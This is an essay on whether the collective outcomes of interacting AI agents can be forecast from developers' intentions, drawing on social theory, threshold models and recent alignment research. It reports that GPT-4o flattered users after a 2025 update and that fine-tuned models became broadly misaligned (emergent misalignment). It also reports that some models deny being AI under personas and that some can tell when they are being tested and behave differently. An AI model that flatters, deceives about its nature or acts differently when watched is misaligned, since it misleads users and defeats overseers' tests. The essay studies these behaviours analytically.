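# Whether the Combined Effects of Many AI Systems Can Be Forecast from Their Developers' Intentions

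## What it means to forecast a collective outcome

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as placing orders, sending messages or moving money. Developers, deployers (the firms that put a model to work) and users each run agents for their own purposes, and these agents interact in the same markets and on the same networks. An aggregate outcome is a fact about the whole group that the agents produce together, such as a price level, a shared convention or a crash. Whether anyone could forecast such an outcome from the purposes behind the agents is a new version of an old question. Economists, sociologists and philosophers of science have long argued about how far one can infer what people jointly produce from what they want, and most of their distinctions also apply to software.

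### A shortage that nobody wanted

A small invented example shows the parts of the problem. Three grocery firms each serve 100 households, and every household eats one bag of rice a week. All three firms buy from one warehouse, which opens on Monday with 400 bags, sells 300 during the week and receives 300 more at the weekend. Each firm has an AI agent do its buying, with the same harmless instruction to keep its customers from running out. Each agent checks the warehouse's stock on Monday morning and orders 100 bags, or 200 if stock is low. The agents differ only in their threshold for low stock, which is below 380 bags for the first firm, below 350 for the second and below 320 for the third.

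One weekend the delivery comes up 30 bags short, so Monday's figure is 370. The first agent orders 200 bags and the other two order 100 each, for a total of 400, and the warehouse sells out. The next delivery is full but brings the stock only to 300. All three agents now order double, 600 bags in total. If the warehouse fills the orders in turn, the first firm gets 200 bags, the second gets 100 and the third gets none, which leaves a hundred households without rice even though deliveries match what the households eat. The following Monday the figure is 300 again, and the pattern repeats for as long as the rules stay in place.

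Four things are easily confused here. The *intention* is what a developer, deployer or user wants an AI system to do or bring about. All three firms had the same good intention. The *starting conditions* are how many systems there are, of which kinds, how they connect and what positions they hold when the interaction begins. In this case, there were three agents, one warehouse and 370 bags. The *response rule* is how an agent's next action depends on what it observes of the others, here through the stock figure. The *aggregate outcome* is the combined result, here the empty shelf.

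Now change one number. If the first agent's threshold is 360 and not 380, then on the Monday with 370 bags everyone orders the usual 100, the full delivery restores the stock to 370, and nothing further happens. Nor does anything happen under the original thresholds if the delivery is only 15 bags short, because 385 is still above 380. The intentions are identical in all three versions. Someone who knew the intentions perfectly and nothing else could not say which version would end with an empty shelf. (Agents that set prices raise the same difficulty, with prices in place of stock.)

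### Unintended is not the same as unforeseeable

We can't tell whether an outcome was foreseeable just from knowing that nobody intended it. No firm wanted the shortage, but a clerk with the three response rules and the delivery note could have predicted it in five minutes. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes aspirin for a headache knows that it will also thin the patient's blood, even though the doctor doesn't intend that effect.

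Whether an outcome is foreseeable also depends on who is forecasting it and what information they have. In the rice case, each firm knew its own agent's rule but not the other two, so no firm could foresee the shortage, even though the information needed to do so existed across the three firms. Other outcomes may be impossible for anyone to forecast, either because they depend on chance or because no method of finding the result is shorter than running the whole process (the idea behind what philosophers call weak emergence). Only these would deserve to be called unforeseeable without qualification, and it takes an argument to show that a given outcome is one of them.

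### Three grades of forecast

People who disagree about whether collective outcomes are predictable often have different kinds of forecast in mind.

A *point forecast* is a statement that one particular outcome will occur, such as "On the second Monday after the short delivery, the three agents will order 600 bags and find 300." It must include a date or a condition and be definite enough to turn out wrong. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, since people often guess right.

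A *probabilistic forecast* states in advance how likely each possible outcome is. Suppose that deliveries are 30 bags short in one week out of fifty, at random, and are otherwise full. The chance of at least one short delivery within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65 percent, and under the original rules one is enough to start the shortage. A single year cannot prove a forecast right or wrong unless the forecast was 0 or 100 percent, so forecasts have to be tested over a long series. About 65 percent of the events to which a forecaster gives 65 percent should occur, a property statisticians call calibration. But calibration is not enough, because someone who always states the long-run average is calibrated and cannot tell a fragile market from a sound one. A common remedy is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability, *o* is 1 if the event occurred and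 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to do better than that to show any skill, and better than the long-run average to show much. A long series is hard to get for real markets, since a given market runs only once.

The economist Friedrich Hayek used the term *pattern prediction* for forecasting what kind of outcome will arise without specifying the instance, time or place. In the rice case, a pattern prediction might be that where buying agents order more as stock falls, and deliveries have no slack, some temporary shortfall will leave shelves empty long after deliveries have recovered. The prediction succeeds if the outcome is of the predicted kind, provided the prediction excludes other outcomes that could easily have happened. A market full of such agents in which stock always recovered soon after deliveries did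 would count against it. "There will be surprises" excludes nothing, so it cannot meaningfully succeed. A pattern prediction is not much help to a household wondering whether it can buy rice next Monday, but it would give the warehouse a good reason to cap the size of orders.

### Ferguson, Merton and Hayek

The idea that people together create things none of them planned goes back at least to the Scottish Enlightenment. Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), described social institutions as the "result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Hayek shortened the phrase and made it the centre of his social theory. He separated "made" orders, which a directing authority arranges, from "grown" ones such as language, money and the common law, which arise as many people pursue separate ends under general rules. Hayek mostly admired grown orders,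 but the concept also covers harmful outcomes such as the rice shortage, which arose in the same way as money.

Ferguson's phrase describes where institutions come from but leaves open whether an observer could have forecast them. Later writers gave opposite answers. Friedrich Engels, in his book on Ludwig Feuerbach (1886), accepted that the conflicts of countless individual wills produce results nobody willed, but held that hidden laws govern those results and that the remaining task is to discover them. On his view, an outcome can be both unintended and predictable. Hayek came to think that precise prediction of the most complicated systems would always be impossible.

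Between them stands the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" asked why people who act on purpose so often get something else. He listed five causes:

- ignorance of facts that bear on the result
- error, including the habit of repeating what worked last time in a situation that has changed
- immediate interests that crowd out thought about later effects
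- basic values that require an action whatever follows from it
- the self-defeating prophecy, where the public forecast of an outcome leads people to prevent it

These obstacles differ in kind. More information would cure ignorance and much error. Someone driven by an immediate interest or a basic value may have all the information needed but never consult it, so a bystander might foresee what the actor misses. Only the self-defeating prophecy undermines the forecast itself. Merton therefore declined to make a general claim about whether social planning was feasible. His list mostly concerns a single actor. The rice shortage fits under ignorance, but each firm lacked knowledge of how other agents would respond, and that gap grows with every agent that joins.

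In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that in economics and other fields that study "essentially complex phenomena", the aspects of events that can be measured are necessarily limited. His example was the theory that unemployment depends on total demand for goods and services. He thought it was probably the only explanation of widespread unemployment with strong quantitative support, but he also thought it was false. Because of this limit, he held that such sciences can offer explanations "merely of the appearance of certain patterns or orders", not of individual events, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*. He insisted that predictions of these patterns can still be tested and refuted by evidence.

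Hayek's argument combines two difficulties that *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of his method, separates. In a data problem, the model is sound but nobody can collect the numbers to fill it in. In a theory problem, the model leaves something out, so even complete data would not yield the outcome. An outsider who suspects that the grocery agents double their orders at some threshold, but cannot see the thresholds, has a data problem. An outsider who knows all three thresholds but has no account of how the warehouse shares out scarce bags has a theory problem, and can predict the shortage but not whose customers go without. Because operators of AI agents can log every action, their data problem may be a good deal milder than it was for Hayek's economists, but logging alone does not help with the theory problem.

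### Whether explaining an event is the same as predicting it

In the middle of the twentieth century, it was close to orthodoxy among philosophers of science that anyone who could adequately explain an outcome, such as a crash, could have predicted it. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) is the classic statement of this view. It defines an explanation as a deduction in which statements of the prior conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, together logically entail E, the description of the event. The deduction must depend on the laws, and the statements must be true and testable by experiment or observation. A prediction has the same form. We are explaining if we already know E and supply the Cs and Ls afterwards, and predicting if we derive E from them before the event happens. On this account, an explanation is incomplete if it could not have served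 as a prediction had someone thought of it in time.

Most everyday explanations fail this standard, as Hempel and Oppenheim knew. "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" would not have let anyone predict the accident, because many tyres burst without causing one. They also discussed the autumn of 1946, when cotton prices fell so steeply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers attributed the fall to one large speculator in New Orleans who feared that his holdings had grown too big and began to sell, which led smaller speculators to panic and follow. Hempel and Oppenheim, without endorsing this explanation, observed that it relies on unstated regularities (some form of supply and demand, and some regularity in how people protect their money) and that nobody could yet formulate these precisely.

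The cotton story has the same parts as the rice case. The speculators' intentions were ordinary and easy to know, since each wanted to avoid a loss. The story left out the response rule, meaning how many smaller holders would sell after a fall of a given size. The newspaper story feels like a forecast, but it would have needed this rule to be one.

By the late 1960s, most philosophers had given up the supposed symmetry of explanation and prediction, after criticisms that Douglas traces in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1957 that people can predict things they cannot explain. Douglas's example is a falling barometer, which is a good sign of rain but does not explain it. Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events that, according to the theory, no one can predict. In 1959, Michael Scriven cited evolutionary biology,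 whose purpose he thought was to explain, not predict. He also objected more generally, in Kitcher's summary, that we often accept a statement as explanatory without knowing how to turn it into a deduction of the event.

The rice case illustrates Scriven's point that an earlier event can be necessary for an outcome, and so help to explain it, while making the outcome only slightly more likely. A short delivery explains the empty shelf because there would have been no shortage without it. But if most short deliveries don't lead to shortages, the delivery would have been a poor basis for predicting this one.

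There is less agreement about what should replace the symmetry. Douglas does not want to restore it, but holds that a scientific explanation ought to generate new predictions and is suspect if it cannot. Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, reports that scientists who reconstruct the past often accept hypotheses about particular events without successful predictions, and that the predictions they do make tend to be too vague to decide much. Cleland may well be right about those sciences, but Douglas's demand is the useful one for someone deciding whether to release an agent into a market. It is also easier to meet with software than with past natural events, because researchers can restart a group of agents under new conditions and check whether their account of the last crash correctly predicts the next run. Douglas defines prediction by what the forecaster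 knows, not by when the event happens, so a claim about a finished run is also a fair test if the forecaster has not seen the result. An account that has only been fitted to the crash it describes has not passed a test of this sort.

### Four answers

Four positions are open on whether intentions and starting conditions are enough to forecast what many AI systems will do together.

- Intentions suffice. Whoever knows what each party wants, and where things stand at the start, can work out the result. The rice case is a counterexample to the unrestricted version, because the same intentions led to an empty shelf or to nothing at all. A narrower version could still hold where the parties' goals leave them only one sensible way to act.
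- Intentions need measured response rules beside them. The forecaster has to observe how the agents actually react to one another, and can then calculate or simulate the outcome. This works perfectly for three grocery agents with fixed thresholds. It is much less obvious for agents whose reactions vary from run to run or shift with the wording of a request.
- The outcome can only be explained afterwards. A single forecast written down beforehand could be luck, but a run of them that did clearly better than the long-run average would refute this for the kind of outcome in question.
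- The structure of the situation suffices, and intentions hardly matter. In the rice case deliveries only just cover what the households eat, so as long as every agent orders at least its usual 100 bags, the warehouse can never win back a bag it has lost. One can say that without knowing what any of the agents is for.

The four conflict only when they concern the same outcome and the same grade of forecast. In a given market, knowing the structure may be enough to predict a pattern, while a point forecast would require knowing every agent's threshold. The firm at the end of the queue in that market could only explain afterwards why its customers had no rice.

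## From a developer's intention to one system's behaviour

In the rice example, each firm's agent followed a threshold that someone had typed in, so only one choice separated the firm's wish from the agent's rule. More steps separate a developer's intention from a language model's behaviour. The developer describes how the model should act and trains it on a measurable stand-in for that description, which leaves the model with certain tendencies. A deployer then adds instructions, and a user brings a goal. Anyone forecasting from the developer's intention must account for all these steps to predict even one system's reply, let alone the effects of many systems on one another.

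### What goes missing at each step

Intentions are easiest to study where a developer has published them in a specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. A specification may still omit some of what the developer intends. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a published specification is unlikely to disclose objectionable aims, such as making a model secretly loyal to somebody. Honest developers leave gaps too, because two principles can conflict in cases that nobody foresaw.

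Next, the developer needs a training signal, a number that goes up when the model does better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models on examples of good answers, then has them write their own answers, scores those answers, and adjusts the models to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it fits the Model Spec and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals affect the result. The score does not include the developer's reason for wanting a behaviour. A developer may want answers that are good for the user, but a thumbs-up only records that the user was pleased.

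Training then produces dispositions, which are tendencies that carry over to situations not in the training examples. The examples never fully determine these dispositions. Suppose every user in the training data who wanted agreement was right. A model that agrees with people only when they are right would get the same scores as a model that agrees with everyone, and a developer who looked only at the scores could not tell which one training had produced.

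The deployer usually gives its instructions in a system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) includes a test conversation in which the deployer of a "HaikuBot" requires exactly one haiku per reply, and a user asks for three to choose from. The correct reply under the Model Spec is one haiku, because the deployer's instruction outranks the user's. Someone who knew only that OpenAI wants its models to be helpful would probably have predicted three haikus.

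Deployers can also lead a model to act against its developer's wishes. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an audit of models against the OpenAI and Anthropic documents, found that one cluster of the remaining violations occurred when the deployer had given the model a persona and users asked whether they were talking to an AI. The system prompt may also not reflect what the company running the model wants. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. Chan cites the incident as a gap in xAI's published safety framework.

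Finally, users may have purposes that the developer did not have in mind. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen less of this only a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The company wanted the default personality to "feel more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks", according to its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Instead, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had explicitly discouraged sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in its Model Spec, so its written intention did not cause the problem.

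The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The small number of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and went ahead with the launch. The rollout finished on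 Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measure roughly the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win, so a flattering model should do well on them.

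OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it is easy to suspect that rewarding approval will produce flattery, so someone could probably have made a pattern prediction. Forecasting how strong the effect would be after several changes had interacted would have required a measurement that nobody took. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and its post reports no experiment in which engineers removed one change at a time to see whether the flattery went away.

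### Emergent misalignment

Flattery was at least close to what the thumbs-up signal rewarded, but researchers have since found changes in behaviour that seem to have little to do with the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took models that had already received safety training and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how far it was from harmful or hostile) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excluded gibberish. The models gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time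 on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not produce the misalignment either, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. The misalignment therefore seemed to depend on the apparent purpose of the training examples as well as their content.

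*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team found the effect by accident. This suggests that the team had not forecast it, but it is little evidence of what other researchers would have expected if someone had described the experiment to them first.

Later experiments found triggers that seem even less likely to cause misalignment. *Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning on odd preferences, aesthetic in one dataset and scatological in another, with no malicious content. On the same eight questions, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 percent) were misaligned after the aesthetic data, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52 percent) after the scatological data. An earlier experiment with deliberately bad code had produced a rate of 4.01 percent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that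 fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, though one might expect such documents to do more damage. Fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did cause it.

When Li and colleagues changed only the format of their datasets, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, misalignment rates fell by 52.5 percent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed that difference, the models could switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Even the control with the security course is unreliable. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters, the models trained on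 insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

No statement of a developer's purpose would mention response lengths or whether advice comes as prose or code. These details seem to decide the result, and a forecaster who knew only the purpose would not have them.

### Forecasting what training will do

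Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment looks mysterious only if one ignores the data. They ran the original model, before any fine-tuning, on the training examples and 822 test prompts, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. The closer a prompt's activations were to the training set's average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. This is good evidence that the spread follows a pattern, but it overstates how well one could forecast a single answer, because the figure compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and comes from whichever layer of the network gave the strongest correlation.

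Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule that would hold across models. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others, such as home repairs. For each pair of topics the rates roughly obeyed

Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained),

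where *p* is the share of answers showing the behaviour, and Φ⁻¹, the probit function, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent so that the points fall on a straight line. The slope β measures how readily the behaviour spreads. Once researchers have fitted α and β on some models, they can measure a new model on the trained topic and read off an estimate for the other.

When tested on models that played no part in the fit, the line explained a median of 94 percent of the variation in sycophancy but only 67 percent in unsafe answers. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of 0.16 on a pair of topics where the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The slope for unsafe behaviour also depends on which layers of the network the developer trains. The method works only after fine-tuning, because someone has to measure the first rate.

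A developer would rather know before training whether it will make a model's behaviour worse. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions on whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given fault, such as deception. They scored forecasters partly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case where the fault increased than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

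A purpose-built forecaster reached 0.801. It combined four pieces of information in a simple statistical formula:

- how often the fault had appeared in earlier training runs
- how coherently the dataset pushed towards that fault, as rated by a language model
- how strongly the dataset pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model showed the fault before fine-tuning

The forecaster's Brier score was 0.134. The fault appeared in about 22 percent of the test cases, so someone who answered 22 percent every time would have scored about 0.17. The forecaster therefore has some skill, but not a great deal. Chen and colleagues also tested it on models stronger than any it had learned from, which is the situation a developer would face. But they measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and only after supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples. They did not test reinforcement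 learning, the stage at which OpenAI had added its thumbs-up signal.

A forecast of "misalignment" is also not enough to predict what a system will do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ markedly in which behaviours had changed. In a market of interacting agents, it would matter whether an agent had become deceptive or merely rude.

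### How closely models follow their specifications

Developers' intentions are still informative. Developers train models to follow their specifications, and newer models do follow them more closely. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split each document into about 200 testable rules and put models through long conversations designed to make them break those rules. Claude Sonnet 4 violated Anthropic's constitution in 15.0 percent of tests, compared with 2.0 percent for the later Sonnet 4.6. Two other studies covered OpenAI's models, one by Guo and Wolfe of OpenAI and the other by Rhodes and Singer (2026) of the firm Confidential Core AI, in *BMMS*.

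| Study | Test against OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o failures | Later model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Wolfe | 596 prompts, mostly simple everyday requests | 28% | 13% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | Adversarial conversations on 197 rules | 11.7% | 3.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| Rhodes and Singer | Direct and adversarial prompts on rules worded as strict requirements | 41.5% | 31.7% (GPT-5.5) |

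All three found improvement, but their figures differ widely, so none can serve as the rate at which a model will break its rules in use. When Rhodes and Singer had three different models grade the same set of GPT-4o's answers, its failure rate on strict rules was 22.5, 35.0 or 42.5 percent depending on the grader, although the ranking of the tested models barely changed. GPT-4o was also graded against a document that OpenAI had revised since training it, so part of its poor result reflects a change in what OpenAI intended.

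Developers also differ widely in how consistently their models meet the company's own guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) found a gap of nearly 20 percent between companies.

It is less clear that models behave this way because of the specification itself. If they did, a model should follow its own developer's document better than a rival's. Claude models did score 12 to 13 points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, but models from companies that wrote neither document also scored 8 to 12 points higher on the constitution, which suggests that it is easier to follow. After Rhodes and Singer subtracted this difference, the advantage on the developer's own document was 3.8 and 2.5 points for two Claude models and −2.7 for GPT-4o, and none of these was distinguishable from zero. With only three models, they could have missed a modest advantage. Still, specifications may predict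 behaviour in good part because recent, carefully trained models follow most reasonable rules, whoever wrote them.

### Tests before release and behaviour in use

Tests of the finished model help a forecaster who sets intentions aside, but they are not fully reliable. The GPT-4o update passed its tests, and the problem is general. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on over 100 experts to review the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). It also found that how models come to behave as they do is often hard to predict, even for their developers.

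More tests would close part of this gap. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and developers could test the very long conversations that, as Chan notes, existing evaluations can miss. A harder problem is that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Adding more tests that such a model can recognise would not improve the forecast much. The auditors of the OpenAI and Anthropic specifications could not rule out that some of the improvement they measured came from models recognising the tests.

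### Nobody holds the list of intentions

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster knows what the developer wants, but nobody knows this for many systems at once. When Chan surveyed the field, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specifications. Deployers can change a model's behaviour considerably through prompts or further fine-tuning, and Chan thinks that statements of their intentions might be more useful than the developers' own, since a bank or a law firm knows better what its system is for. Whether deployers should publish such statements is still an open question, and users do not publish their goals.

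Some of these intentions are commercial secrets, since a trading firm would lose money by revealing what its agent was after. Intentions also change. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a living document, and a deployer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. Hayek would have recognised the difficulty as a shortage of data, which disclosure rules can reduce somewhat. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office, which could give one regulator a partial list of what developers say they want. The list would not include deployers' own instructions, such as those a grocery firm gave its buying agent last week.

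## How small individual differences change what a crowd does

Someone who knew exactly how each member of a group would respond to the others could calculate what the group would do, but a small error about one member could make the answer badly wrong. Social scientists worked this out for human crowds, first with simple models and later with experiments on thousands of people.

### One hundred people in a square

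In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. Thresholds differ because people differ in how much they would gain from a riot and how much an arrest would harm them. The risk of arrest falls as the riot grows.

One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the same window breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so only one person riots.

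The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference that no ordinary survey of attitudes would detect. Granovetter supposed that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. He concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". He also cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law or particularly want to. They joined in once others had started because they could not admit this without losing status, and an observer would have thought they were all willing thieves.

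### When only the spread changes

One might object that this example depends on a gap in exactly the wrong place. Granovetter therefore tried thresholds that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 25. He held the average fixed and varied the standard deviation, a measure of spread (about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average). The riot grows according to

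r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. It stops growing when F(r) = r.

As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. A tipping point is a value like this, past which a small further change moves the whole group to a different outcome.

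According to the formula, with a standard deviation of 12, two-thirds of the thresholds lie between 13 and 37, and the riot stalls at about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, two-thirds lie between 12 and 38, and the riot grows to about eight people after five rounds, 23 after nine, 45 after ten and 93 after eleven. The wider spread gives slightly more people low thresholds, just enough to carry the riot past the point where it would have stalled. A forecaster who knew the average threshold perfectly and the spread to within 10 percent could not say whether the riot would stall or grow.

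### How much a forecaster can do with thresholds

No one knows in advance exactly who will join a crowd. Granovetter considered a city where 1 percent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and where crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no one riots. Another 14 percent will contain one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1, so only one person riots. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Forecasters can't predict what a particular crowd will do without knowing its members, but they can calculate these probabilities with simple arithmetic.

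Some outcomes are also much more stable than others. When Granovetter's team gave people friends in the crowd, whose behaviour counted for more than that of strangers, the riot of 100 usually collapsed, and the most common result was one rioter. The crowd that had produced one rioter hardly changed, and rarely produced more than five or ten. Someone who did not know who was friends with whom could therefore have forecast the second crowd's behaviour fairly safely, but not the first's.

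Thresholds are hard to measure before people act on them, which limits the method's use. Granovetter reports one test, by David Dozier in 1977, on the spread of family planning through 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate women's thresholds from their other characteristics, then predicted the outcomes in the remaining five. Where his estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. Where they explained more than half, it did far better and was often almost exactly right. But the test was small, and some of the characteristics he used could not have been measured before the women made their choices, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would have worked as a true forecast.

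### Segregation from mild preferences

Not every crowd is sensitive to small differences. In a model from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), the details of the result vary a great deal but its general character does not. Schelling scattered equal numbers of two kinds of piece at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares, leaving about a third empty. Each piece stands for a resident, who is content if at least half of the neighbours on the eight surrounding squares are of the same kind. A discontented resident moves to the nearest empty square that meets this demand. Each move can make others discontented, so the moves continue until everyone is content.

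At the start, on average, about half of a resident's neighbours were of the same kind as the resident. When Schelling moved residents in order from the centre outwards, the average rose to between 80 and 83 percent. When he started from the upper left corner, it rose to about 90 percent. No resident had asked for more than half, and a regular pattern such as a chequerboard would have satisfied everyone.

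The order of moves decided where the clusters formed and how large they grew. This is *path dependence*, in which the final outcome depends on the order of early events, including chance ones. Granovetter's riot lacks it, because with fixed thresholds the same people end up rioting whatever order they check the crowd in. Someone who knew Schelling's rule but not the order of moves could not predict which group would hold which squares, but could safely make the pattern prediction that large clusters would form.

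The prediction needs the exact rule, though, because "people mildly prefer their own kind" is too vague. When residents required only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, segregation was slight, and it rose rapidly as that share increased from about 35 to 50 percent. Schelling knew beforehand that any settled arrangement would give everyone at least the share they required, but he found only by moving the pieces that it gave them much more. American Scientist (2013) observed that although researchers had simulated dozens of variants of the model, they had proved little about it mathematically. For a long time, then, confidence in the pattern came mostly from seeing it appear repeatedly.

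Schelling's model also supports Granovetter's warning about inferring motives. Similar clusters formed when residents wanted three neighbours like themselves and did not care who else lived nearby. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, but did not claim that they mattered less. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, says the model has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America arose. The model cannot settle that claim, but it also cannot show that mild preferences were the cause, since other causes could produce the same pattern.

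### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested path dependence on real people by running the same small market several times. The market was a website, Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Over two experiments, 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

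The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest in each experiment among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so a song could attract later visitors in one world because a few early visitors happened to like it, and go unnoticed in another.

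The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. They measured its unpredictability by averaging the differences in its share of downloads between every pair of worlds. Each world had only about 17 to 21 downloads per song, so luck alone would have produced some differences. The researchers therefore made 1,000 random splits of the independent group into halves of about 700 people and measured how much the songs' shares differed between the halves. In more than 99 percent of comparisons, the difference between two worlds was larger than the difference between two halves.

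Salganik and colleagues found that better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, while songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks.

The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second listed them from most to least downloaded, which made popularity more conspicuous. The worlds then differed more from one another, and the gap between hits and flops widened. However, the researchers had recruited visitors for the two experiments from different parts of the same website, so 36 percent were female in the first and 74 percent in the second. They doubted that this mattered much, but it makes the comparison between experiments less reliable than comparisons within each one, where visitors were assigned at random.

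Salganik and colleagues concluded that such markets have inherent limits on predictability "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This goes a little further than their evidence. Random assignment made the worlds statistically alike, but they still contained different people who arrived in a different order. Someone who knew that order and how each visitor would respond to what they saw might have been able to calculate each world's chart. But nobody could have had this information before the visitors arrived, and more market research on the songs or on teenagers would not have provided it.

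### How much of a cascade is predictable

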